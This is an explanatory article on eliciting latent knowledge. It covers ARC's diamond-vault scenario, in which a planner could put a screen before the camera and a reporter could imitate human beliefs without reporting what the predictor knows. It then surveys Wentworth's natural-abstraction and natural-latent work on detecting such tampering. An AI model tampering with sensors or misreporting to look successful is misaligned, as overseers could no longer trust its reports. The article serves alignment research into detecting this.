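# John Wentworth on eliciting latent knowledge as translation between world models

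## The diamond in the vault and the problem of an honest reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report information it has that its visible outputs do not show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people want. Usually the problem needs no special method, because people can check the model's answers, reward the right ones and penalize the wrong ones. The problem is harder when the model has information that people lack and nobody can check its answers.

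John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, took up the problem two months later. ARC wanted to train a model to answer questions honestly, while Wentworth proposed looking inside the predictive model for concepts that humans share. Both approaches start from the same story about a diamond.

### The vault

A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but has no idea how to work the actuators well enough to stop a serious thief, so an AI system does it. One part of the system is the predictor. It takes in what the camera has shown so far, together with a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The other part is a planner, which runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. (ARC has people rate some predicted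 videos and trains a further model to imitate the ratings, so that the search can run without a person watching every clip.)

Now suppose one of the available plans puts a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows the diamond on its pedestal while the thief steals the real one behind it, so the predicted video looks perfect. The planner ranks plans by how the video looks, so even without any intent to deceive, it will choose the screen if that is more reliable than fighting off a thief.

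The obvious fix is to add more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues support but don't want to rely on. Enough sensors may work against simple plans but fail against complicated ones, and adding them puts the owner in an arms race with the security system. The researchers would rather ask the predictor what is going on.

That only makes sense if the predictor has the answer. The reason to think it does is that it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the screen goes up, such as the screen ripping, and it could hardly do that unless something in its internal computation stood for the screen. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knowing." They work from clear cases, in which some feature of the computation tracks the fact in question and the predictor makes better forecasts because of it.

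### Two reporters with the same score

ARC adds a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The only trustworthy data for training the reporter comes from situations that people understand. So the first proposal is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while, because its plans are easy to follow and its attempts at tampering are clumsy. People watch, answer the questions, and use their answers to train the reporter by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error. They hope that a reporter with a perfect record on easy questions will also be honest on hard ones.

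At least two very different reporters would have that perfect record. The direct translator answers with what the predictor knows, put in human terms. The human simulator answers with what a human seeing the same evidence would believe. Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a trap stops the thief in plain view | Yes | Yes |
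| Training: the thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| Later: a flawless screen goes up between two camera frames, and the thief takes the diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the human label in the first two rows, so they get the same training error and the data favors neither. The third row is the one the owner cares about, but it can't go into the training set because a person watching that video would label it "Yes."

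If anything, the data favors the human simulator over the direct translator. The labels come from humans looking at videos, and the human simulator copies that process. Whenever a labeler makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator, which is penalized for giving the correct answer.

Better labels only partly solve the problem. ARC considers having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates a naive observer would then fail in training, but one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of would still pass. That reporter would miss only the tricks no human could think of, and a powerful planner may find many of those.

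### Bayes nets and the cost of translation

The two reporters behave identically in training, so the next idea is to choose between them by their structure. Penalizing complexity seems to favor the honest reporter, the direct translator, because it needs only something like a dictionary. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it.

ARC's answer depends on what the dictionary has to translate, and to make that precise it assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with a probability distribution given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

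P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In a tiny net for the vault, "a thief gets in" might point to "the diamond is gone," which points to "the camera shows an empty pedestal." Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the early video and the planned actions and infers everything else, including the later video. The human sees the whole video and infers where the diamond is.

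The two nets need not contain the same variables. In ARC's illustration, the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault," "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country," whereas the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, since it only requires finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the human's values covers that spot. The human simulator instead takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's net and then does inference in the human's net.

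An ontology is the set of concepts in which a model or a person represents the world, and a difference between the AI's ontology and the human's is called an ontology mismatch. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), identifies learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's as the core difficulty. In the textbook example, a predictor represents the world as atoms while its owner thinks in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely. They worry more about a messy mismatch, in which much of what happens inside the predictor doesn't resemble any concept a person would recognize.

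With this mismatch, the argument for simplicity can fail. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's net. The direct translator has to connect the human's net to the predictor's, so it may have to grow as the predictor's net grows, with no obvious limit. To count the people in a room, for example, it might have to work up from fields to atoms to molecules to solid bodies. At some size the honest translator becomes more complicated than the simulator, and a penalty on complexity then selects the simulator.

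ARC works this out in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The inhabitants see only counts of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. To say whether an object is at a given place, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern, which takes space proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the inhabitants' rules about how objects behave, which ARC assumes grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator therefore needs more space than the human simulator. It also takes longer to run because it has to match the pattern cell by cell.

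Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics version is unrealistic and that the real world has only finite complexity. They are also noticeably less sure about running time than about complexity. The predictor has already done its own inference, which a direct translator could reuse, while a human simulator has to do fresh inference for every question. If someone could collect questions that make that inference hard enough, answering honestly might take less computation than simulating a human, and ARC could not rule this out.

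The human simulator might also be detectable through the statistics of its answers. Suppose the planned actions have some innocent-looking property, such as repeatedly reading the same spot in memory, that actually helps corrupt the camera. Given that property, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a real defense, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. The human doesn't see why the property matters and thinks both are equally rare. So whenever the video looks fine, the human simulator assigns equal probability to each. Over many cases it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas independent events would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern, so a trainer could penalize the correlation. ARC responds that a reporter could learn to fake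 its correlations too, perhaps easily, but calls its general argument for this "very far from watertight."

All of this assumes, as ARC does, that a correct translation exists. ARC says in a footnote that it has no precise account of what the translating functions should do or why anyone should expect to find them. Wentworth had already been working on the pointers problem, which ARC regards as essentially equivalent to its own.

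### The worst-case standard

In the arguments above, ARC deliberately dismisses sensible ideas because of predictors that nobody has built. It treats research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the strategy fails. That world has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be likely, and one good counterexample is enough to reject the strategy.

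The breaker must show an unambiguous failure, in which the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. The breaker can use a case where a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, but not one where someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is still the same diamond. The builder's solution may use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone would take.

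Within those limits, the breaker can propose extreme cases. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, posted in January 2022, Christiano allows for tampering that no later action reveals, because it connects the camera and the actuators to a convincing simulation of the vault.

ARC is this strict because it fears that methods which work on human-level systems will fail soon afterwards, too fast for anyone to develop replacements. Strictness also saves time, because toy cases are quick to analyze. But the standard can reject a method that would have worked on every predictor anyone ever trains. This puts any approach that relies on how models tend to turn out, as Wentworth's does, at a disadvantage. Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists at all. ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) record 197 proposals and 32 prizes, with $274,000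 awarded in all, counting honorable mentions.

### Wentworth's posts and sudo's

LessWrong's index page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, lists two posts by Wentworth, both dated 15 February 2022. One is about what the theory of natural abstraction implies for ELK. In the other, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth looks for cruder ways to detect the screen. He drops the natural-language reporter because he thinks training an honest one is harder than the rest of the problem combined and probably beside the point.

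A third post, *The ELK Framing I've Used*, published by the LessWrong user sudo on 19 September 2022, can easily be confused with these. Sudo says at the outset that it adds nothing new to ELK. The post divides the problem among three systems: an optimizer M that pursues some goal, such as guarding the vault; a predictor P that observes M and forecasts how M will change the world; and a describer D that gives feedback on any state of the world.

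In sudo's first strategy, D learns from human ratings to classify worlds as good or bad, and P tells people what D would think of the world M is about to bring about. This fails because M may produce a world that only looks good. In the second strategy, D turns readings from many sensors into a rich text description, and people rate the text. Sudo expects this to be more robust because people can produce and rate a much wider range of texts than camera images. But M can still feed D sensor inputs that make it describe a good world.

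A comment under the post objects that this would be quite hard for M, which would have to emulate P, D and a human rater to find the right inputs. That difficulty may be some reassurance about a free-standing optimizer, but not much about the planner in ARC's vault, which already has the predictor and a model of human ratings and needs only to search.

The larger difference is that ARC's reporter has access to the predictor's internal state, so it might detect the screen from there. Sudo's D judges the world from its sensors, and P reports a forecast of D's verdict. If the sensors are fooled, the verdict will be wrong, even when P's own computation represents the trick accurately. Sudo proposes no way to read the concepts P uses to represent the trick.

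## Finding the diamond in the predictor's own expectations

Wentworth's post on natural abstraction proposes a way to read a predictor's concepts without training a reporter. He looks for the diamond in the predictor's probabilities by working out which pieces of information the predictor uses in many places. The mathematics was not ready in February 2022, and he offers this as a sketch of how the method should look once it is.

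The sketch depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns where concepts come from. A natural abstraction is a summary of information that bears on many separate parts of the world. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use those abstractions, and the abstractions consist of whatever information about a thing still matters far away from it. His example is a water bottle. Six numbers give its position and orientation, however many particles it contains, and given a few such numbers, the fine details of its parts are roughly independent of one another. If the hypothesis holds, searching a predictor for such summaries should turn up things that people recognize.

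### One summary for many frames

The search starts from the predictor's distribution, P[Observations | Actions]. For any planned sequence of actions, it gives the probability of every possible video in a single episode. The distribution may be wrong about the world, but that doesn't matter because the aim is to find out what the predictor expects.

Wentworth treats the video as a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which could be whole frames or small patches of pixels. These are strongly correlated, since the same diamond sits in the same vault in frame after frame. He wants a summary F(X) that accounts for the correlation, so that most of the variables are roughly independent once F is known:

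P(x₁, …, xₙ | F) ≈ P(x₁ | F) × … × P(xₙ | F)

The complete video would satisfy this trivially, so F must also have lower entropy than the video, meaning it takes fewer bits to specify. F would include the look of the vault and the diamond, and any tiny imperfection visible in many frames. It would leave out a speck that appears only in frames 192 and 193. Those two frames would stay correlated, so the independence holds only for most variables.

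### How resampling finds the summary

Two days earlier, Wentworth had described a way to compute F in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). He starts from the thought that a good concept is redundant. Someone can learn what pencils are made of from any of a great many pencils, and can then apply the knowledge to all the others. So he destroys the information in one place at a time and checks whether the other places can restore it:

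1. Start with a value for every variable, such as one complete predicted video.
2. Pick a variable at random, throw away its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. See what information about the starting values survives. That information is F.

A coin toss and a written record of it can each be used to redraw the other after it is thrown away. If the record is always right, every redraw restores the original value, so the result of the toss is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after a hundred redraws almost no information about the original toss is left.

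Many imperfect copies can together preserve information that a single imperfect copy would lose. Wentworth considers a stick and a large number of noisy measurements of its length. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 measurements, each off by about 1 mm. Redrawing the length from the measurements, or the measurements from the length, shifts the average by only about 0.01 mm, and a hundred such steps shift it by about 0.1 mm. The length therefore persists through many steps, even though no single measurement is exact. Information about a scratch on the diamond would persist in the same way if thousands of blurry frames showed the scratch.

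But it would not last forever, because with a finite number of variables and no impossible combinations, resampling eventually erases all the initial information. Wentworth gets his exact results by letting the number of variables go to infinity, and he acknowledges skipping the question of which limit to take first. A commenter objected that his main theorem assumes a suitable F and never shows that a small one exists in any realistic setting. The same commenter worried that the procedure depends on the observer's probabilities, so different observers might get different abstractions. For ELK, this dependence is partly an advantage, because the observer is the predictor and the owner wants to know how the predictor represents the world. But it leaves open whether a person's abstractions would match the predictor's.

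Resampling improves on an earlier result of Wentworth's, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The theorem is that when information passes through many layers, such as the layers of air between a toaster and a distant thermometer, any information the later layers don't preserve almost perfectly is eventually lost. That is why energy, volume and the number of molecules are enough for long-term predictions about a box of gas. Under the theorem, each direction in which information travels may need a different summary, whereas resampling gives one summary for all directions. Wentworth's arguments for both results are loose, but *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his work by other researchers, includes a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem.

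### What the diamond becomes

"The diamond" doesn't appear in F as a single item. One part of it is a shape with certain optical properties. If someone blacks out the diamond in most of the frames, one remaining frame is enough to make a good guess at what the blacked-out frames showed.

The pixels depend on where the diamond is in the picture and how it is turned, as well as on its shape, so its position and orientation at each moment are another abstraction. A few visible patches are enough to estimate them, and that estimate, together with the shape and the lighting, can be used to predict each remaining patch more or less separately.

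Wentworth also finds an abstraction in how the diamond moves. Its position and orientation at two successive moments can be used to estimate where it will be at the next. The same relationship holds for any three successive frames, so it too is redundant information that the predictor could learn from many different parts of the video. This law of motion is the only one of these abstractions that applies when the diamond is out of sight.

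### The screen test

Suppose a screen showing a simulated diamond goes up partway through the video. If the simulation is imperfect, the diamond on the screen is a separate abstraction, because its frames are consistent with one another but not with the earlier frames. Wentworth tests for this using the predictor's expectations. Suppose the predictor thinks some imperfection might show up in the early frames. If seeing it there would be no evidence about the later frames, the later frames show a different diamond.

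Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The predictor gives the real diamond a 1/2 chance of having a small flaw, and each frame correctly shows whether the flaw is there 90% of the time. At the outset, the chance that a given late frame will show a flaw is 0.50. Once an early frame has shown one, the chance rises to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The mutual information between the two frames measures how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is 1 − H(0.82) ≈ 0.32 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

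| What the late frame shows | Chance of a flaw there after an early sighting | Information shared with the early frame |
|---|---|---|
| The real diamond | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| A generic diamond on a screen, flawed half the time | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A faithful recording of the real diamond on a screen | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |

The owner doesn't need to know whether the diamond really has a flaw, and it doesn't matter how good the fake looks. A screen that always showed a perfect diamond would also score 0 bits, because its picture wouldn't depend on what the early frames showed.

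But the recording passes. (A screen that exactly reproduced one of the vault camera's own frames, errors included, would share a full bit with that frame, which is suspiciously high, but a thief could avoid this by using a separate recording with its own errors.) The diamond's position would reveal the recording only if the picture were misaligned, so that the diamond seemed to jump when the screen went up. The diamond's motion wouldn't reveal it as long as the diamond was supposed to sit still. The owner could add a step to the plan that nudges the pedestal and check whether the predicted video changes, since an ordinary recording wouldn't respond. But a thief who knew about the nudge could make the picture respond too.

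### Cameras the planner ignores

In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth makes a similar comparison between sensors. He holds some of them out from the planner. The predictor still forecasts their readings, but the planner chooses the actions A that maximize

E[u(Obs after the plan begins) | do(A), Obs before the plan begins]

Here Obs covers only the ordinary sensors, u scores how good their readings look, and do(A) means that the system carries out A. The formula doesn't include the held-out readings, so the planner gains nothing by faking them. If faking them would use up anything that could help it fool the ordinary sensors, the planner won't fake them. The owner can then compare the two sets of predicted readings and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

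The planner might still fool the held-out sensors by accident. One commenter imagined two identical cameras side by side on the ceiling, one of them held out, and a screen some distance away that blocks both. Another expected the problem to get worse with more ordinary cameras, because the easiest way to fool many of them is something like a counterfeit diamond, which fools every camera. That commenter thought the method would work best if the owner held out a whole type of sensor. For example, a scale under the pedestal would show a drop in weight if a picture replaced the diamond.

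The alarm also loses value each time someone responds to it. If the owner keeps adjusting the system until the mismatch disappears, the adjustments may select for plans that fool both sets of sensors. A commenter called the proposal a one-time recipe for finding out that you have failed to solve ELK, and Wentworth agreed. Someone else thought "one-time" was too strict, because a clean result after several failures is still some evidence of honesty, though weaker with each attempt. The first commenter accepted the logic but feared that a safety team planning on several tries would fool itself.

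Unlike the planner, an outside thief may want to fool the people watching, which would give the thief a reason to cover every sensor. How much the owner can do depends on what the thief knows. A thief who doesn't know about the flaw will fail the screen test, with the early frames serving as the held-out data. But if the screen was up before the first frame, the owner has no real footage to compare with, and Wentworth considers that case unsolvable even in principle. He also sees little hope against a thief who can run the predictor, look at its forecast and do something else. He assumes for ELK that the thief has no such access, but he wouldn't assume this for alignment in general.

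The remaining case is a thief who can't run the predictor but has the real diamond and uses it to generate the picture on the screen. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that the predictor's distribution over observations, P[Obs | do(A)], may be exactly the same for a plan that ends in theft as for one that doesn't. No test of the predicted video alone, whether of flaws, position or motion, can then tell the plans apart. Wentworth has no solution, but he expects one to exist because the actions still carry information about whether the thief succeeds.

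A commenter suggested giving the camera a deliberate defect, such as a scratch or a watermark, that nobody could learn about by studying the diamond. This might catch a thief who sends a false signal down the camera's cable. It wouldn't catch a thief who puts a screen in front of the lens, because the camera would add the same defect to its picture of the screen.

### Running the predictor's model forward

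Using the information in the actions requires working out what happens behind the screen, and the predictor may never have done that, because it only has to forecast the video. It needs to represent the screen, but if nothing behind the screen will affect a later frame, an efficient predictor can skip the calculation. Its internal state would then not contain the real diamond's location, so even a perfect reading of that state wouldn't reveal it.

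Wentworth suggests doing the calculation for the predictor. If its abstractions include the law of motion, a person could take the diamond's last visible position and run the predictor's model forward from there. He acknowledges that this is more like extracting a model of the world and computing what it implies than extracting latent knowledge. It is also much harder than his example makes it sound. A rule that extrapolates from two frames to the next will predict that a motionless diamond stays on its pedestal indefinitely. To find the theft, the simulation has to include the thief and correctly predict what the thief does where the camera never shows.

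*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Wentworth, Alex Flint and Rob Miles, describes how such shortcuts could make even ARC's direct translator give a wrong answer. Suppose a plan feeds every sensor a simulation of the undisturbed vault and never lets the real readings back in. The predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond. Because the simulated diamond behaves just as the real one would have if nobody had acted, the predictor can save computation by using its old diamond variable for the simulated one. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator looks up that variable and answers "Yes," even if the thief has taken the real diamond. This shortcut requires a simulated diamond that matches the original in every detail, so it arises in just the cases that the screen test also misses.

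The owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, because the predictor must have represented the tampering before it could take the shortcut. But another plan might build a new AI, smarter than the predictor, and the predictor might represent only that the video will go on looking normal. It might then have no variable for the tampering either, and the owner would have to think of asking about the new AI. According to the post, each case has a revealing question, but the list of necessary questions could be long.

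In the comments, a reader proposed building the planner, predictor and reporter on the same shared layers, so that the reporter could use the planner's information about its own plan. The post's author agreed that the examples wouldn't apply to such a system. The examples show a limit on ELK when the reporter has no access to the planner, and ARC's report hadn't required that access.

### Separating the diamond from the wall

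Wentworth's test would catch some screens, but nobody could apply it to a large predictor in 2022. He said the calculation was too slow for big models, where he expected interesting results. Each resampling step draws one patch of video given all the others, and the procedure needs a great many steps. Commenters noted that image models trained to fill in hidden patches already learn to do something similar, but filling in a patch doesn't by itself produce F.

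Apart from computation, the biggest open problem Wentworth names is that resampling gives a single F for everything. The diamond's shape, its position at each moment, the wall and the lighting are all mixed together in one fairly arbitrary code. A new diamond on a screen might increase the number of values F can take, but so might many other changes in the scene. The mixing also weakens the screen test. If the same lamp lights the vault and the screen, early and late pixels will share information about the lamp, and someone could mistake that for evidence that the diamond is the same.

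Wentworth's proposed fix is to resample some variables more often than others. If the procedure redraws the pixels showing the diamond more often than the rest, information about the diamond will disappear sooner than information about the wall, which separates the two. This works because most of the information about the diamond is in particular pixels. Redrawing the odd-numbered pixels more often wouldn't separate them, since the diamond and the wall both cover odd and even pixels. He hadn't worked out the mathematics and suspected he might need yet another formulation of natural abstraction to do it. The fix can also only sort information that is in the video. Once the screen is up, no pixels show the real diamond, so its later position has to come from running the model forward.

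If all this worked, the owner would have a set of separate parts and would still need to recognize one of them as the diamond. Wentworth says he aims to find "human-legible latent structure" in the predictor, and he relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis to make the parts recognizable. His post does not include a second, human model to translate the predictor's model into. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start with two models of the same environment and ask when the latent variables of one must be functions of the latent variables of the other.

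## When one model's concepts can be expressed in another's

Wentworth asked how one model's concepts relate to another's well before he wrote about ELK. *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. Most pictures of that world look ordinary, so the person ranks it about as high as a world without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, they probably come from news reports, and the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

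The person cares about the genocide itself, which the pictures only sometimes reveal. Wentworth calls it a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that explains the observations. He argues that most of what people value is latent. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, but never find out. An AI that optimizes a person's estimates of latents will end up optimizing whatever biases those estimates.

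Having the person rank the AI's actions instead of pictures may not be better, because nobody can work out all the consequences of an action and the person's model of the world may be wrong. The action may not even fit into that model, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's.

The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Some latents have no counterpart. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, an AI can do nothing to make them happier. The concept of a tree is more likely to have a counterpart, because examining one tree tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern. If the AI uses the person's model, it takes on the person's errors,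 but if it uses its own, the person's latents may not be defined there. Wentworth considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

Five years later, Wentworth and Lorell gave "correspond" a precise meaning. A latent in one model can be expressed in another if it is a function of the other model's latents, so that anyone who knew the values of those latents could work out the value of the first.

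### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models both include two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂ but may disagree about everything else. They may also explain those probabilities with entirely different latents, L for Alice and M for Bob. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the worry that models with identical predictions can have nothing in common internally.

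A latent mediates between the observed parts if they are independent of one another once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | M) = P(x₁ | M) × P(x₂ | M)

The latent then has to account for all the information the parts share. Wentworth and Lorell require this of both agents' latents, since a latent that left some of the correlation unexplained would be incomplete. The summary F that Wentworth looked for in video had to meet a looser version of this condition.

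A latent L is redundant if each part, X₁ and X₂, is enough on its own to recover it, so that L = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. For example, any small patch in a picture of a bike may reveal the bike's color.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk do not help predict those of a distant chunk.

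### Why Bob's latent must determine Alice's

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates. Alice computes L from X₁, so Bob can compute it too. Because they agree on predictions, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are also certain to be equal in Bob's model. The rest takes four steps:

1. Given M, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. So f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given M, because processing two independent quantities separately can't make them dependent.
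3. Both of these are L, so L is independent of itself given M. For any value l, this means P(L = l | M) = P(L = l and L = l | M) = P(L = l | M)².
4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Once M is known, every value of L is therefore either certain or impossible, so M determines L.

This argument doesn't require Alice's latent to mediate, because any redundant latent is a function of any mediating one. If Bob's latent is natural too, it is also a function of Alice's, because hers mediates. Each then determines the other, and the two differ only in how they label their values.

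Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also give an error bound. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about L that can remain after seeing just one of the parts. Then

H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(L | M) is the average uncertainty about L that remains once M is known. To see why, imagine learning X₁ after M. That leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about L. What X₁ reveals about L is at most what it reveals about X₂, which is ε_med, plus the ε_red bits of L that X₂ might not settle.

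The paper also proves a converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediating latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because once X₁ is fixed, it can't vary with X₂. So L must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. In this sense the conditions are the most general possible, but only because Bob can choose such odd latents. If Alice knew that Bob's concepts were more like her own, a weaker condition might be enough.

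The theorem helps with some of the 2020 examples. A person's concept of a tree is a good candidate for a natural latent, since separate trees carry much of the same information. A ghost's happiness is a poor candidate because no two parts of the world reveal it. A stranger's happiness could be natural over the stranger's face and voice, even for someone who never meets the stranger, since the theorem requires only that both models include X₁ and X₂.

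### A thousand flips

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and someone flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Alice's latent is the bias, and Bob's is the bias together with the result of flip 1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the flips.

| Latent | Are the halves independent given it? | Does the first half reveal it? | Does the second half reveal it? |
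|---|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| The bias and flip 1 | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| All of the first 500 flips | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who guesses that the bias is 0.7 whenever most of the 500 flips are heads, and 0.3 otherwise, will be wrong less than once in a billion billion tries. So Alice's latent is natural to an excellent approximation and must be a function of Bob's, which it is, since Bob can ignore flip 1. But Alice can't recover Bob's latent from hers. Even if she knows that the bias is 0.7, flip 1 still has a 30% chance of being tails, which leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

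The result depends on how Alice and Bob divide up the data. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, each would leave about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so the bound would be 1.76 bits, which is useless for a quantity that contains only one bit. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with die rolls and recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

The contents of the parts also matter. Suppose someone copies the result of flip 1 onto the end of the record, so that both halves include it. The bias doesn't account for this shared result, so Alice's latent no longer mediates between the halves. Bob's latent becomes the natural one, and Alice has to add flip 1 to hers.

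If the bias could be anything between 0 and 1, no finite number of flips would reveal it exactly, but the bias would still largely determine coarser quantities. In the paper's worked example, someone flips such a coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips usually gives the same median, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so someone who knew the bias could name that median correctly at least 94% of the time.

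### What this guarantees in the vault

Let Alice be the owner of the vault and Bob the predictor. Alice wants to know whether Bob's latents determine her concept "the diamond is on the pedestal." Let X₁ be the camera's video and X₂ the readings from a scale under the pedestal. In ordinary episodes, each reveals whether the diamond is there. If Bob's latents explain why the video and the scale agree, those latents must determine whether the diamond is there. This partly explains why a translation should exist, which ARC had only assumed.

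But the theorem's guarantee that a translation exists doesn't help anyone find it. Suppose the predictor used an encrypted copy of the video as its latent. The copy would satisfy the mediation condition, and the diamond's presence would be a function of it, but computing that function could require breaking the cipher. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so ARC's worry about ontology mismatch remains.

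Tampering is a more serious problem. An exactly redundant latent is a function of the video alone, so identical videos give it the same value. If a plan fools both the camera and the scale, f(X₁) and g(X₂) still agree, and the predictor's latents still determine the value they agree on. But that value shows only that the sensors register a diamond, which we could also have learned from a human simulator.

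The owner could insist that L stand for the real diamond and accept a small error. Suppose a plan fools both sensors in one episode out of 1,000, and the sensors are right in the rest. Seeing a diamond on camera then leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether one is there, and the theorem's bound comes to about 0.023 bits. But the bound is an average over episodes. If the predictor's latents left the answer a coin toss in every fooled episode, that would add only 0.001 bits to the average. A planner that searches for good-looking video may pick a plan from those episodes.

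A better choice would be parts of the world that are harder to fake, such as what two inspectors would find if they walked into the vault. The theorem allows this even if no inspector ever goes in. But both models would need to include those variables, and a predictor trained to forecast video may not include them.

Both models would also have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A superhuman predictor and a human generally make different predictions, which is the reason for using the predictor. But the assumption covers only X₁ and X₂, and small disagreements should do little harm. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that if a distribution factors in a certain way, any distribution close to it approximately factors in the same way. A large disagreement can break the proof. Suppose the owner is sure that the camera and the scale will always agree, while the predictor gives a 49%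 chance that a plan will fool only the camera. In the predictor's model, f(X₁) and g(X₂) then often differ, and the proof fails at its third step. The owner can look for parts of the world where the two models do agree, but they are least likely to agree about the complicated plans that make ELK necessary.

### Latents with noise in them

The redundancy condition used so far requires each observed part to give almost complete information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet this condition and also mediate "deterministic natural latents". Their earlier work used a weaker kind, "stochastic natural latents", for which each part only has to give as much information about the latent as both parts together.

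A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where "∃" means "there exists," gives an everyday example. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, the mirror tells you nothing more about your skin. Once you've seen the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so it is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The deterministic one would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. (Another commenter pointed out that this works only if fog and goosebumps respond to about the same range.)

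The difference matters for translation because Alice could attach a private die roll to her latent and it would still be a stochastic natural latent, but nothing in Bob's model would determine the roll. In the forum version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell recall that an earlier draft based on stochastic latents needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. To justify using only deterministic latents, they wanted to show that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but the approximate case was hard enough that they offered a $500 bounty for it in April 2025.

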